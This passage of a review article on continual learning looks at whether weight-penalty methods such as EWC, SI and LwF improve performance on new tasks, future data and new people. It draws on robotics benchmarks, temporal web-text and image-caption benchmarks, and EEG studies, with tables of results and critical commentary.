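A second benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), avoids most of these complications by training simulated robots to imitate people instead of learning by trial and error. This training uses no critic, no random exploration and no store of experience that has to be emptied. For each task, the robot gets 50 demonstrations recorded by a human operator, along with camera images and a written instruction.

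The benchmark has 130 tasks, and the main tests use four sets of ten. In one set, the robot must tell identical bowls apart by their positions. In another, it handles a new object each time, and in a third, the objects stay the same but the goal changes. The fourth has longer tasks that mix all of these. In each pair of figures below, the first is average success while learning a task and the second is forgetting. Both are for the design that worked best overall, an image network followed by a transformer.

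| Task set | Fine-tuning | Replay | PackNet | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.55 / 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.33 |
| Objects | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.69 |
| Goals | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.48 |
| Long tasks | 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues call the first figure forward transfer, but it is a success rate averaged over eleven checks during training. It doesn't subtract the success rate of a robot trained from scratch, so we can't use it to tell whether earlier tasks helped. We can still use it to compare weight penalties directly with fine-tuning.

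EWC learned less well than fine-tuning on all four sets, and also with the two other network designs tested. Replay did much better than EWC here, which supports the idea that replay's failure in Continual World came from the reinforcement learning set-up. But replay never beat fine-tuning on new tasks, and PackNet fell well behind on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that PackNet leaves too little of the network available for each long task.

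EWC learned new tasks poorly and also forgot a lot, which is strange because a badly chosen λ would normally cause only one of these problems. On the object tasks, it forgot nearly as much as fine-tuning. On the long tasks, its measured forgetting was low, but it had learned little that it could forget. Poor importance weights may explain both problems, in which case no value of λ would fix them. Liu and colleagues used λ = 50,000 and report no search over other values. Their results show that this version of EWC worked badly, but they are weak evidence about what a carefully tuned version could do.

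It is also unclear whether the penalty stopped the robots from fitting the new demonstrations. EWC sometimes had a lower training loss than replay or PackNet but still had a poor success rate. Small errors can build up as a robot moves, taking it into positions that no demonstration covered, so a robot can imitate each recorded action quite accurately and still fail the task. The penalty holding the network away from the new optimum may therefore explain only part of EWC's failure here.

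Starting from a pretrained network didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues pretrained networks on 90 short tasks before the ten long ones, and found that this could make later learning worse. They pretrained on only 4,500 demonstrations, 50 per task, so the result may not apply to robots pretrained on much larger and more varied collections.

### Stalled learning without a penalty

Agents can also retain old tasks well but learn new ones poorly even when training uses no weight penalty. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Banyan, a grid world where an agent moves around a map and combines objects to make a requested item. The agents trained on ten collections of tasks in turn, and the researchers varied how many different tasks each collection contained.

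With up to 256 combinations of map and task structure at the hardest level, agents kept getting better at learning new collections. Their success rate at the end of each collection rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With up to 65,536 combinations, this rate barely changed, from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth. Meanwhile, success on the first collection rose from 0.77 to 0.93, although the agents had stopped training on it.

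The agents with the most varied training also performed well on each new collection before training on it, starting at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but further training added little. Seth and colleagues think that the updates kept improving skills common to all the collections rather than those specific to the newest one. Replay, separate output layers and continual backprop, which resets little-used units to restore plasticity, did not solve the problem.

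The study tested no weight penalties, so it can't show whether EWC would reduce or worsen the stall. Continual World has only ten distinct tasks, so the same effect is unlikely to explain its results. The stall is still a reason to include a fine-tuned control in any experiment with many varied tasks, because without one a researcher could easily blame the penalty for a stall that would have happened anyway.

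### When the robot changes gradually

The main evidence in favour of penalties comes from Chua, Precup and Richards's *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026). They argue that real environments often change gradually, whereas most experiments switch tasks abruptly. They trained four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, to walk or run forward while their mass kept changing. In a second environment, an agent moved through four slippery rooms, where the chance of a random action replacing its chosen one rose and fell over time.

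EWC did better than two methods that try to restore plasticity, continual backprop and replacing the network's last layer with a fresh one partway through training. Synaptic consolidation did better still. It keeps a chain of copies of the network's weights, each changing more slowly than the one before, with neighbouring copies pulling on each other. The chain therefore retains both a faster and a slower record of the past, whereas EWC pulls the weights towards a single earlier setting. Chua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in these environments was instability, not a lack of plasticity.

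The comparison here differs from the one in Continual World, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Continual backprop generally failed to beat the same agent without it, and on the humanoid it collapsed completely. Replacing the last layer also worked badly. Beating these methods is therefore weak evidence for EWC, and comparing EWC with the unmodified agent is more informative. Chua and colleagues also scored total reward during the drift rather than how well the agent learned a new task, and they note that they did not measure plasticity directly.

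The kind of change between tasks matters more. The walking robots had the same goal throughout, and in the main experiments their mass rose and fell in a noisy but regular cycle, so old solutions kept becoming useful again. This resembles the fluctuating optimum in the one-parameter model, where a penalty improved performance on the next period. In Continual World, every task in the first pass has a different goal, so staying near the old solution helps less.

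The same difference could explain why the two studies disagree about the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Chua and colleagues applied EWC to it, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues found that protecting it was harmful. A robot's old estimates of which movements lead to reward are still roughly right when it gets slightly heavier, but mostly useless when the goal changes from closing a tap to pulling a stick. The slippery rooms fit this explanation less well, because the agent alternated between two tasks with opposite rewards. However, it encountered each task twice, so its old estimates could become useful again.

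Their version of EWC was probably also gentler. It recalculated the importance weights every 10,000 steps rather than at the end of each task. If it updated the reference weights at the same time, the penalty would have kept the network close to its recent weights and done little to keep it close to much older ones. But limiting change was not enough by itself, since PPO, a popular algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the agent's behaviour, also struggled with the changing bodies.

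Chua and colleagues repeated some experiments with less regular changes in mass, including an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random drift that tends to return to its average. Synaptic consolidation still helped, although its advantage varied with the body and with what it was protecting. EWC was tested only with regular cycles, so the experiments give no direct evidence about how it would handle a robot whose joints wear out steadily and never recover.

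## Do regularisation methods help when data drift over time?

Regularisation methods usually don't help with future data when data drift over time. The benchmarks in this section measure zero-shot forward transfer to later months or years. The largest test so far used language models trained on eleven years of web pages, one month at a time. EWC reduced forgetting but made the models slightly worse at predicting later text, and LwF had almost no effect. EWC did help with mathematics questions, for which older web pages were more useful.

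### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, put together an early broad test of this kind. It has six tasks from five sets of dated records:

- telling boys from girls in American yearbook photographs (1930–2013)
- recognising land use in satellite images (2002–2017)
- predicting whether a hospital patient will return within 15 days, and whether a patient will die in hospital (2008–2019)
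- sorting news headlines by topic (2012–2018)
- sorting research papers by field from their titles (2007–2022)

In the main test, a model trains on data from the years before a cut-off and is tested on data from the years after it. Models are much less accurate on the later data. A model trained on all the early yearbooks together classified 98% of photographs from those years correctly, but only 80% of photographs from later years.

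These are average scores on future data over three runs. They are accuracies in %, except for hospital deaths, where the score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | A-GEM | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 82.0 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Satellite images | 44.3 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
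| Hospital readmission | 62.2 | 66.4 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Hospital deaths | 63.4 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 72.9 |
| News headlines | 69.6 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Paper titles | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 45.9 |

Yao and colleagues use joint training as their baseline, but it mixes all the earlier data together, which EWC and SI cannot do, so fine-tuning is a fairer comparison for them. EWC scored below fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, though mostly by less than two points. A-GEM, which stores some old examples and tries to keep average performance on them from falling, did no better overall. The one large gain was EWC's 4.2 points on readmission, which may be noise because joint training's score on that task had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs.

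The penalties may also have been too weak to have much effect. On satellite images, SI matched fine-tuning to two decimal places, both on average and in the worst year, which suggests that its penalty did nothing. The SI penalty strength was 0.1 on every task, and the EWC strength was 0.5 on all but one. Wild-Time is therefore decent evidence that default settings don't help, but we can't infer much from it about stronger penalties.

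Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement, both for a version of the test that updates the model in every period. The first is that most continual-learning methods aim to prevent forgetting, whereas Wild-Time measures performance on future data. This is surely right, since no term in these methods' objectives concerns later data. The second is that the methods that do aim at forward transfer, such as A-GEM, had shown gains only on artificial sequences of tasks, such as image collections that researchers had divided up by class. This is more a caution about the earlier evidence than an explanation, because it doesn't explain how natural drift differs from artificial sequences.

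The choice of model also affects how quickly accuracy falls as data drift. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared network designs on yearbook photographs, product reviews and paper abstracts, but did not test any continual-learning penalty. The designs that were most accurate on the period they were trained on lost accuracy fastest on later ones. Large pretrained networks with frozen weights and a small trainable output layer started out less accurate but declined more gradually. This does not show that penalties help, even though freezing weights has the same effect as an infinitely strong penalty. The frozen networks had learned from broad collections of images or text before the experiment began, whereas a continual-learning penalty preserves what the model learned earlier in the same sequence.

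### Eleven years of web pages

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, run at Apple and the University of Washington. It used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each language model had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters and trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on the other 113 snapshots in order. Training used 220 billion tokens in total or, for the larger model only, 440 billion. That left about 1 billion tokens for each later snapshot on the smaller budget and 2.9 billion on the larger one.

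Li and colleagues tested twelve versions of each model, saved about a year apart, on text from past, current and future months. They scored each version by its log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the score of a reference model of the same size trained on all the months together. A difference of 0.145 on future text means that the model's perplexity was about 16% higher than the reference model's.

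The reference model trained on only 220 billion tokens. A model with a budget of 440 billion can therefore beat it and get a negative score, so comparisons between methods are safest within one budget. These are the results for 3 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens:

| Method | Past | Current | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, standard learning-rate schedule | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
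| Fine-tuning, falling peak rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, half of each month's tokens | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, equal shares for all months | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, equal shares and falling peak rate | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

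EWC cut the loss on past text by a third but raised it on current and future text. Although the increase on future text was only 0.7% in perplexity, it was not noise, since three runs of the standard schedule agreed to three decimal places. No method beat plain fine-tuning on future text.

LwF's scores are identical to fine-tuning's. Li and colleagues chose a weak setting for LwF because stronger ones made every score worse. LwF therefore had no useful setting here, which is stronger evidence against it than a tie alone. Both penalties also took about 30% more computing time in this implementation, which the comparison doesn't account for.

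On the smaller budget, EWC does almost as well as fine-tuning. With 3 billion parameters, it scored 0.162 on future text against 0.161 for fine-tuning, and with 1 billion parameters, 0.155 against 0.154. One likely reason is that the model takes fewer steps each month, so it stays fairly close to its old weights even without a penalty. Li and colleagues also tuned the penalty strength on the smaller budget, so it may have been too strong for the larger one.

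### Tuning on the first ten months

Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months of data, because a developer in 2014 could not have tuned a method on web pages from 2024. On those months, EWC seemed to help very slightly. With λ at ten million, it scored 0.0389 on future text (lower is better), compared with 0.0394 when the penalty was negligible. A λ ten times larger worsened that score to 0.0462 and also worsened results on past text, presumably because the model had never properly learned the later months.

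The tiny advantage became a tiny disadvantage over the full eleven years. Learning rates followed a similar pattern. Peak rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 tied on future text over the ten tuning months, at 0.039, but the higher rate did slightly better over all the months, at 0.161 against 0.163. Ten months is too short to show how much worse a model does when it changes slowly, so anyone who tunes a penalty on a short stretch of data may pick one that is too strong for a long deployment.

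### What each method pays for remembering

In the results for 440 billion tokens, performance on future text closely tracks performance on current text. Compared with fine-tuning on the standard schedule, EWC does worse by 0.022 on current text and 0.007 on future text. Half-and-half replay does worse by 0.018 and 0.006, equal-shares replay by 0.055 and 0.019, and lowering the peak learning rate from month to month by 0.009 and 0.003. In each case, the drop on current text is about three times the drop on future text. A model that learns less from current text also does slightly worse on future text, and which method limited its learning hardly seems to matter.

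The methods differ much more in how much forgetting they prevent for that price:

| Method | Improvement on past text | Cost on current text | Cost on future text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Falling peak learning rate | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Replay, half of each month's tokens | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Replay, equal shares for all months | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.019 |

Half-and-half replay beats EWC on past, current and future text at once. Even the falling learning rate, which needs no Fisher information and no copy of the old weights, prevents nearly as much forgetting as EWC for less than half the cost. (On the smaller budget EWC compares better with the falling learning rate. It prevents slightly less forgetting and costs less than half as much on current text.)

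Replay also has a drawback, since every version did worse on future text than fine-tuning, with scores from 0.151 to 0.166. Giving each month an equal share of the tokens is a particular problem in a long sequence, because by the last month fewer than one token in a hundred is new. Li and colleagues prefer to give half the tokens to the current month. Combined with a falling learning rate, that version scored −0.002 on past text, 0.016 on current text and 0.154 on future text. On this general web text, it matched or beat periodic retraining in almost every comparison, with 62% less computation.

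Periodic retraining scores poorly on future text partly because the newest model is often more than a year old. Retraining also gives old months as much weight as recent ones, which is probably a mistake under the drift model if the data follow a trend.

### Does web text follow a trend?

To apply the drift model's prediction, that penalties hurt under a trend and help under fluctuation, one has to know how web text changes.

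Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how text changed over time in three large collections drawn from Common Crawl. Vocabulary, grammar, topics and meaning all moved further from their 2013 starting point almost every year. They also trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text and tested it on the other years. Loss rose with the gap between the training year and the test year, and it rose more when models were tested on later text than on earlier text.

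Some of this drift comes from changes in how the archive collects pages rather than changes in the web itself, but the effect on a model trained on the archive is the same. The sharpest yearly change was in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled.

The growing distance from 2013 could reflect either a steady trend or a random walk, since a random walk also tends to move away from its starting point. The drift model predicts that a penalty hurts in both cases. The measurements make it unlikely that web text as a whole fluctuates around a fixed centre.

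EWC's overall effect on future text therefore has the predicted sign, but its size is harder to explain by a pure trend. Under a pure trend, the penalty should harm performance more on future data than on current data, but in TiC-LM it did three times as much harm on current text as on future text. A mixture of trend and fluctuation would explain this. Some of what a model learns from a month's web pages is probably specific to that month, so failing to learn it does little harm later.

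### Fast-moving and slow-moving subjects

Li and colleagues also tested their models on particular subjects, without changing the training data. Two tests use the official documentation of the software libraries PyTorch, which appeared in 2016, and NumPy, which dates from 1995. Two more use accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programming, and its sister site for mathematics. The first two columns of numbers give scores on future material for the runs with 3 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens. The last two give the change from fine-tuning to EWC in the runs with 220 billion tokens. A plus sign means EWC did worse.

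| Subject | Fine-tuning | EWC | Change, 3 billion parameters | Change, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | 0.175 | 0.211 | +0.003 | +0.017 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.142 | 0.155 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.013 | 0.000 | −0.009 | −0.011 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.065 | 0.059 | −0.003 | +0.005 |

EWC made future PyTorch documentation and Stack Overflow answers harder to predict in all three settings, and made mathematics answers easier to predict. The NumPy result is less reliable because the gain at 440 billion tokens is only about three times the standard deviation between runs, and with the smaller model EWC made NumPy predictions worse.

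This broadly fits the prediction, since programming tools change quickly and mathematics doesn't. But mathematics doesn't fluctuate either; it mostly stays the same while the rest of the web moves away from it. Li and colleagues found that snapshots from before February 2016 were the most useful for the mathematics questions. A model that fine-tunes on later snapshots gradually loses that knowledge and does worse on all mathematics questions, including those people will ask next year. EWC slows the loss, so its gain on future questions comes from retention, even though it is measured as forward transfer. The gain would probably shrink if the later snapshots contained as much good mathematics as the early ones.

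PyTorch is the opposite case. The test covers versions from 2021 to 2024, while the early snapshots predate the library. EWC raised the loss on past versions as well, from −0.020 to 0.055, so it didn't help the model remember them. A penalty can only protect what the model has already learned, and here it mostly hindered the model from learning about PyTorch.

Replay follows the same pattern. Giving half the tokens to old months improved the future score on mathematics from 0.013 to −0.011 and on NumPy from 0.065 to 0.044, but worsened it on PyTorch from 0.175 to 0.189 and on Stack Overflow from 0.142 to 0.158. In these four subjects, the outcome seems to depend much more on where the useful text lies in the sequence than on whether a method preserves old knowledge through a penalty or through old data.

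Wikipedia should provide a cleaner test of the prediction, because Li and colleagues separated passages that had changed between monthly editions from passages that had not. If the prediction is right, a penalty should help more, or harm less, on the unchanged passages, but its effect was about the same on both. On the larger budget, EWC raised the future loss by 0.002 on both kinds of passage. On the smaller budget, it lowered the loss by 0.002 on changed passages and 0.003 on unchanged ones. This counts somewhat against the prediction. However, the test may not be sensitive enough to settle it, since models often did best on a given edition of Wikipedia years after training on the web snapshot from the same month.

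With the smaller budget, EWC also improved scores on past, current and future text from the web archive's Wikipedia and news pages, at both model sizes. The gains on future text were small. With the larger model, the score improved from 0.074 to 0.071 for Wikipedia and from 0.109 to 0.108 for news. Both kinds of page made up a much smaller share of the archive after 2017, so here too EWC may have helped by preserving knowledge that was scarcer in later snapshots. With the larger budget, EWC made scores on future text slightly worse.

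### Images and captions

TiC-LM grew out of an earlier benchmark for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) assigned dates to 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from the web, covering 2014 to 2022, and trained models on them in seven yearly steps. They also built two smaller benchmarks of four steps each, one from Flickr and one from Reddit. As in TiC-LM, the drift is real. New subjects such as COVID-19 appear in the later years, and the word "mask" comes to refer to surgical masks rather than fancy dress.

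The main score is the percentage of cases in which the model picks the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, so higher is better. Garg and colleagues tested EWC at four strengths on a medium-sized sample of the web data:

| Method | Past | Current | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.7 | 26.4 | 14.9 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 14.8 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
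| EWC, λ = 100 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| EWC, λ = 400 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 14.0 |
| LwF | 25.6 | 26.6 | 14.9 |
| Replay of all old data | 33.8 | 26.4 | 15.1 |

Every increase in the strength of EWC's penalty worsened performance on past, current and future data, even though the penalty is meant to reduce forgetting. A plausible explanation is that these models, which started from random weights, were still getting better at matching pictures to words in general. Each new year of data therefore improved performance across all years, and a penalty that limited learning reduced that benefit. TiC-LM's models had already trained on 110 billion tokens before the penalty was first applied, which may be why EWC did reduce forgetting there.

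LwF gave mixed results. It raised the future score on the Reddit data from 27.5 to 28.4, lowered it on the Flickr data from 23.7 to 23.2, and made no difference on the web data, while using about 20% more computation. (The text of the paper credits LwF with a 7% improvement in backward transfer on the medium web sample, but the table of results shows a drop of 0.1 points.)

Replay improved future performance in TiC-CLIP but harmed it on general web text in TiC-LM. The gains in TiC-CLIP were large on the small benchmarks, from 23.7 to 27.6 on Flickr and from 27.5 to 33.4 on Reddit. On the bigger web samples, replay raised scores only from 41.1 to 41.2 and from 56.8 to 57.1. Differences in the amount of data probably explain this. The reported batch sizes and step counts imply that a model without replay went over each year's Flickr or Reddit pairs roughly 9 to 25 times. With that much repetition,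 old pairs are useful simply as extra training data, even if they are a little out of date. A regularisation penalty adds no data, so it cannot help in this way.

The number of steps also matters. With four or seven yearly batches, replaying all earlier data still leaves a substantial share of training for the newest year, but with 114 monthly batches the newest month gets only a small share.

### Noisy signals and changed facts

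Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the difference between fluctuation and lasting change, though neither tested EWC. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) updated Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with eight methods. One of them, self-distillation, is close to LwF. It trains the model on new data while pulling its predictions towards those it made after the previous stage.

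One experiment trained a model on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether the share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Each report gives only weak evidence about the price, and many patterns that seem to predict it in one year are coincidences of that year, so a regularisation penalty should help. Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62% by the end of the sequence, while ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance.

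The result agrees with the prediction, but it is not strong evidence. A lasting pattern would probably also work on years the model had already trained on, yet self-distillation's accuracy on those years stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The average also covers fewer future years as training proceeds, so part of the rise could come from the change in which years are averaged, or from the model favouring an answer that happened to be common in the final years.

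A different experiment used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The model had to replace the outdated facts and leave everything else alone. Self-distillation struggled to learn the new facts, as expected of a method that penalises departures from the model's old answers. More surprisingly, it also damaged facts that had not changed. Its score on those fell from about 0.30 after the first update to 0.15 after the third, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that the model keeps even the correct answers it is meant to preserve.

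Some drift causes little forgetting for a regularisation penalty to prevent. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trained models on Ukrainian court decisions from before and during the full-scale war. General-purpose language models trained in chronological order lost no accuracy on pre-war cases, while training in reverse order caused severe forgetting. The study's explanation is that later decisions add new legal terms but still use the old ones. Training on recent cases then also rehearses much of the older material. The exception was a model with earlier training on legal texts, which lost 5.6 points on pre-war cases even in chronological order.

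## Do they help when each new distribution is a new person or clinic?

Regularisation methods don't reliably help with each new person or clinic, judging by the two studies that come closest to testing this. In the first, models learned to recognise emotions from EEG recordings of one person after another. Regularisation methods reduced forgetting, but they did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than fine-tuning on the next person. In the second, a brain-scan model moved from one group of patients to another, and EWC's forward transfer was just as inconsistent.

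This is surprising because people arrive in no particular order, so this setting is closer to the fluctuating optimum in the one-parameter model than to the moving one. In the fluctuating case, a penalty lowered the expected error on the next distribution.

### Why a new person is difficult

EEG electrodes sit on the scalp, so the signal depends on a person's skull and physiology as well as on brain activity. Age, electrode contact and the testing environment also affect it, and muscle movements and heartbeats add noise. Recordings from the same person also vary from session to session. In *SPICED*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that most EEG models therefore generalise poorly to people outside their training data.

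An emotion-reading system has to work for future users who are not in its data set. Training it on each new user first would require labelled recordings, and the labels usually come from asking people how they felt. *Prototype-Guided Non-Exemplar Continual Learning for Cross-subject EEG Decoding* (2025) notes that privacy and memory limits often rule out replaying raw recordings. A weight penalty is appealing here largely because it doesn't need replay.

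Some EEG papers use "stability" in an unusual sense. *Adaptive Data Compression and Reconstruction for Memory-Bounded EEG Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as retaining knowledge useful for future people and measures it on people held out of training. In such papers, better stability means better performance on new people rather than less forgetting.

### One person after another

Peire and colleagues used two public data sets of people watching film clips. DREAMER has 23 people, recorded with a cheap, portable 14-channel headset. The model had to choose among four classes, each combining high or low arousal with pleasant or unpleasant feeling. SEED has 15 people, each recorded in three sessions with 62 channels, and three classes: negative, neutral and positive.

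The researchers held out a fifth of the people and trained a small convolutional network, EEGNet, on the others one at a time, with 30 passes through each person's data. They compared fine-tuning with online EWC, SI and MAS over five random seeds. After training on each person, they tested the model on everyone in the sequence. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was high for the person it had just trained on and low for earlier and later people.

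They also varied the penalty strength, λ. Weak penalties gave results similar to fine-tuning, a middle range raised average accuracy on the people seen so far, and strong penalties left the network unable to learn much. Backward transfer kept improving as λ rose, partly because the network had learned less and so had less to forget.

The table shows results at the chosen strengths, with zero-shot forward transfer in percentage points. The last column gives the F1 score on the held-out people. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

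| Data and method | Just after learning (calculated) | Final average | Backward transfer | Forward transfer | Held-out F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER, fine-tuning | 79% | 29.7% | −51.9 | 2.6 | 0.22 |
| DREAMER, EWC | 58% | 34.9% | −24.4 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| DREAMER, SI | 63% | 33.7% | −30.8 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| DREAMER, MAS | 71% | 33.2% | −39.7 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| SEED, fine-tuning | 80% | 52.4% | −29.9 | 15.1 | 0.46 |
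| SEED, EWC | 65% | 52.2% | −14.3 | 17.1 | 0.44 |
| SEED, SI | 69% | 50.9% | −19.3 | 15.8 | 0.43 |
| SEED, MAS | 69% | 50.1% | −20.9 | 16.0 | 0.42 |

(The calculated column assumes sequences of 18 and 12 people, and that the backward transfer figures describe the end of the sequence.)

EWC roughly halved forgetting on both data sets, but it lowered accuracy on each person just after training on them, by about 21 points on DREAMER and 15 on SEED. Peire and colleagues call the gains in average accuracy near-negligible. That seems a little harsh for DREAMER, where EWC raised the final average by 5 points. On SEED, all three penalties gave a slightly lower final average than fine-tuning.

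Every penalty gave slightly worse forward transfer than fine-tuning on DREAMER and slightly better forward transfer on SEED. But the held-out scores were slightly better than fine-tuning's on DREAMER and slightly worse on SEED. Both scores measure performance on people the model has not trained on, so a real effect would probably go in the same direction in both. Most of these differences are likely to be noise.

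### What five seeds can show

Peire and colleagues tested whether each method's forward transfer was higher than fine-tuning's. The six p-values ranged from 0.175 to 0.686, so none was close to significant. Two of them don't match the averages in the table. MAS on DREAMER, for example, has a p-value below 0.5, although its average is lower than fine-tuning's. The tests may have used slightly different figures, but correcting the mismatch probably wouldn't reveal a clear gain.

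The results are also compatible with a moderate effect. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over five independent runs, a rough 95% interval for EWC's advantage in forward transfer is −2.0 to +1.3 points on DREAMER and −0.6 to +4.7 on SEED. The study therefore found no reliable gain. It did not show that penalties harm performance on new people, and could not have, because the study tested only for improvement.

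The DREAMER results are especially uninformative because the held-out scores, 0.22 to 0.25, are about what guessing among four classes would give. The models had learned almost nothing about emotion that applied to new people, so a penalty had little useful knowledge to preserve.

The way the researchers split each person's data may help to explain this. They cut the recordings into three-second windows and put windows from the same film clip in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge slight leakage where the two sets meet. But every window from a clip has the same label, so a network that learns any quirk of that clip's recording can label the test windows without detecting emotion. Some of the 79% accuracy just after learning may come from such quirks. Remembering them would improve backward transfer without helping the network classify a new person's emotions.

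### The order of people

Changing the order of the training people made far more difference than changing the method. Peire and colleagues kept the seed and the choice of people fixed, shuffled the order five times, and tested on one held-out person from each data set. These are the F1 scores for the person from SEED:

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
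| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Testing only the first order would have shown EWC helping by 0.13, while testing only the fifth would have shown it hurting by 0.26. The averages are almost identical. With this much variation, estimating the average difference for this one person to within 0.05 would take about fifty orders. Testing on more people would reduce the number of orders needed, but few studies use close to fifty. *EvoBrain* (2026), which trains EEG models on a series of different tasks, reports three orders, and many studies report one.

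The order in which a model is trained on people evidently matters just as much without a penalty as with one. On SEED, the gap between the best and worst order was 0.19 for fine-tuning and averaged 0.19 for the three penalties. On DREAMER, both figures were 0.14. These results count against Peire and colleagues' explanation that the penalties cause this sensitivity because the first few people determine which parameters become hard to change. Fine-tuning may be just as sensitive because the model depends heavily on whoever came last.

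### Do the other explanations hold up?

Peire and colleagues offer three more explanations: unreliable importance weights, conflict between different people's data, and importance that accumulates until the network can barely change. The third is well supported, as an earlier section described, but it mainly explains why the network learned each new person less well. It explains less about the network's accuracy on people it has not yet trained on.

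EWC measures a parameter's importance by its average squared gradient, which equals the gradient's variance plus the square of its mean. If a parameter's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, its importance is 1.01, nearly all of it from the variance. At a minimum, the average gradient is zero, so importance comes entirely from variance. This becomes a problem when the variance comes from muscle artefacts or wrong labels, because the penalty then protects parameters that respond to noise.

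The tests of this idea gave mixed results:

- **EWC:** its estimate came close to the true Fisher information with about 500 examples, which is the number the main experiments used. Too small a sample is therefore not the problem. Whether the Fisher information itself describes the loss well on such noisy data remains untested.
- **SI:** smaller training batches made the gradients noisier and the importance weights larger, with correlations above 0.9 on both data sets. But if noise inflates every importance weight by a similar factor, a lower λ cancels it out. Only errors in the relative sizes would do lasting damage.
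- **MAS:** its importance weights depended less on batch size, as the researchers had predicted, yet it did no better on new people than the other two. This suggests that noisy importance weights were not the main obstacle.

Successive people's data often pushed the weights in opposing directions, with or without EWC. This conflict helps explain why training on one person helped so little with the next under any method, but it doesn't explain how a penalised model should compare with a fine-tuned one. A more direct test would be to check whether the pairs of people with the most conflict also had the worst transfer.

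### Do earlier people have anything to teach?

Peire and colleagues conclude that EEG varies too much for data from earlier people to help much with later ones. They did not train a model on all the earlier people's data together, which would have shown how much there was to transfer.

*EEG-World* (2026) suggests that quite a lot of what a model learns from some people can transfer to others. Its model predicts the EEG of people watching videos, and was tested on 24 people whose data had not been used to develop it. With the main model frozen and only a small linear layer fitted to each person, it beat the best linear model for 23 of the 24. A version trained on 41 other people reached a correlation of 0.255 with 33 minutes of a new person's data, while a linear model fitted to all of that person's data, typically 5.7 hours, reached 0.246.

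Most of the transfer came from what the model had learned about how EEG signals change over time. The learned link between the video and the brain's response added little for a new person, and on two other recording devices the frozen model only matched the linear models. So the pessimistic conclusion may hold for responses to a film, which emotion recognition depends on, but not for EEG in general. The small layer was also trained on some of the new person's data, which a zero-shot test does not provide.

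Transfer to a new person may also depend on which earlier people the model draws on. The method of Zhou and colleagues compares each new person's recordings with those of earlier people, then replays data from the most relevant ones and starts from a blend of their models. EWC has no such selection step, so it protects the parameters that mattered for all the earlier people, including those who have little in common with the next one.

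### Brain scans from different groups of patients

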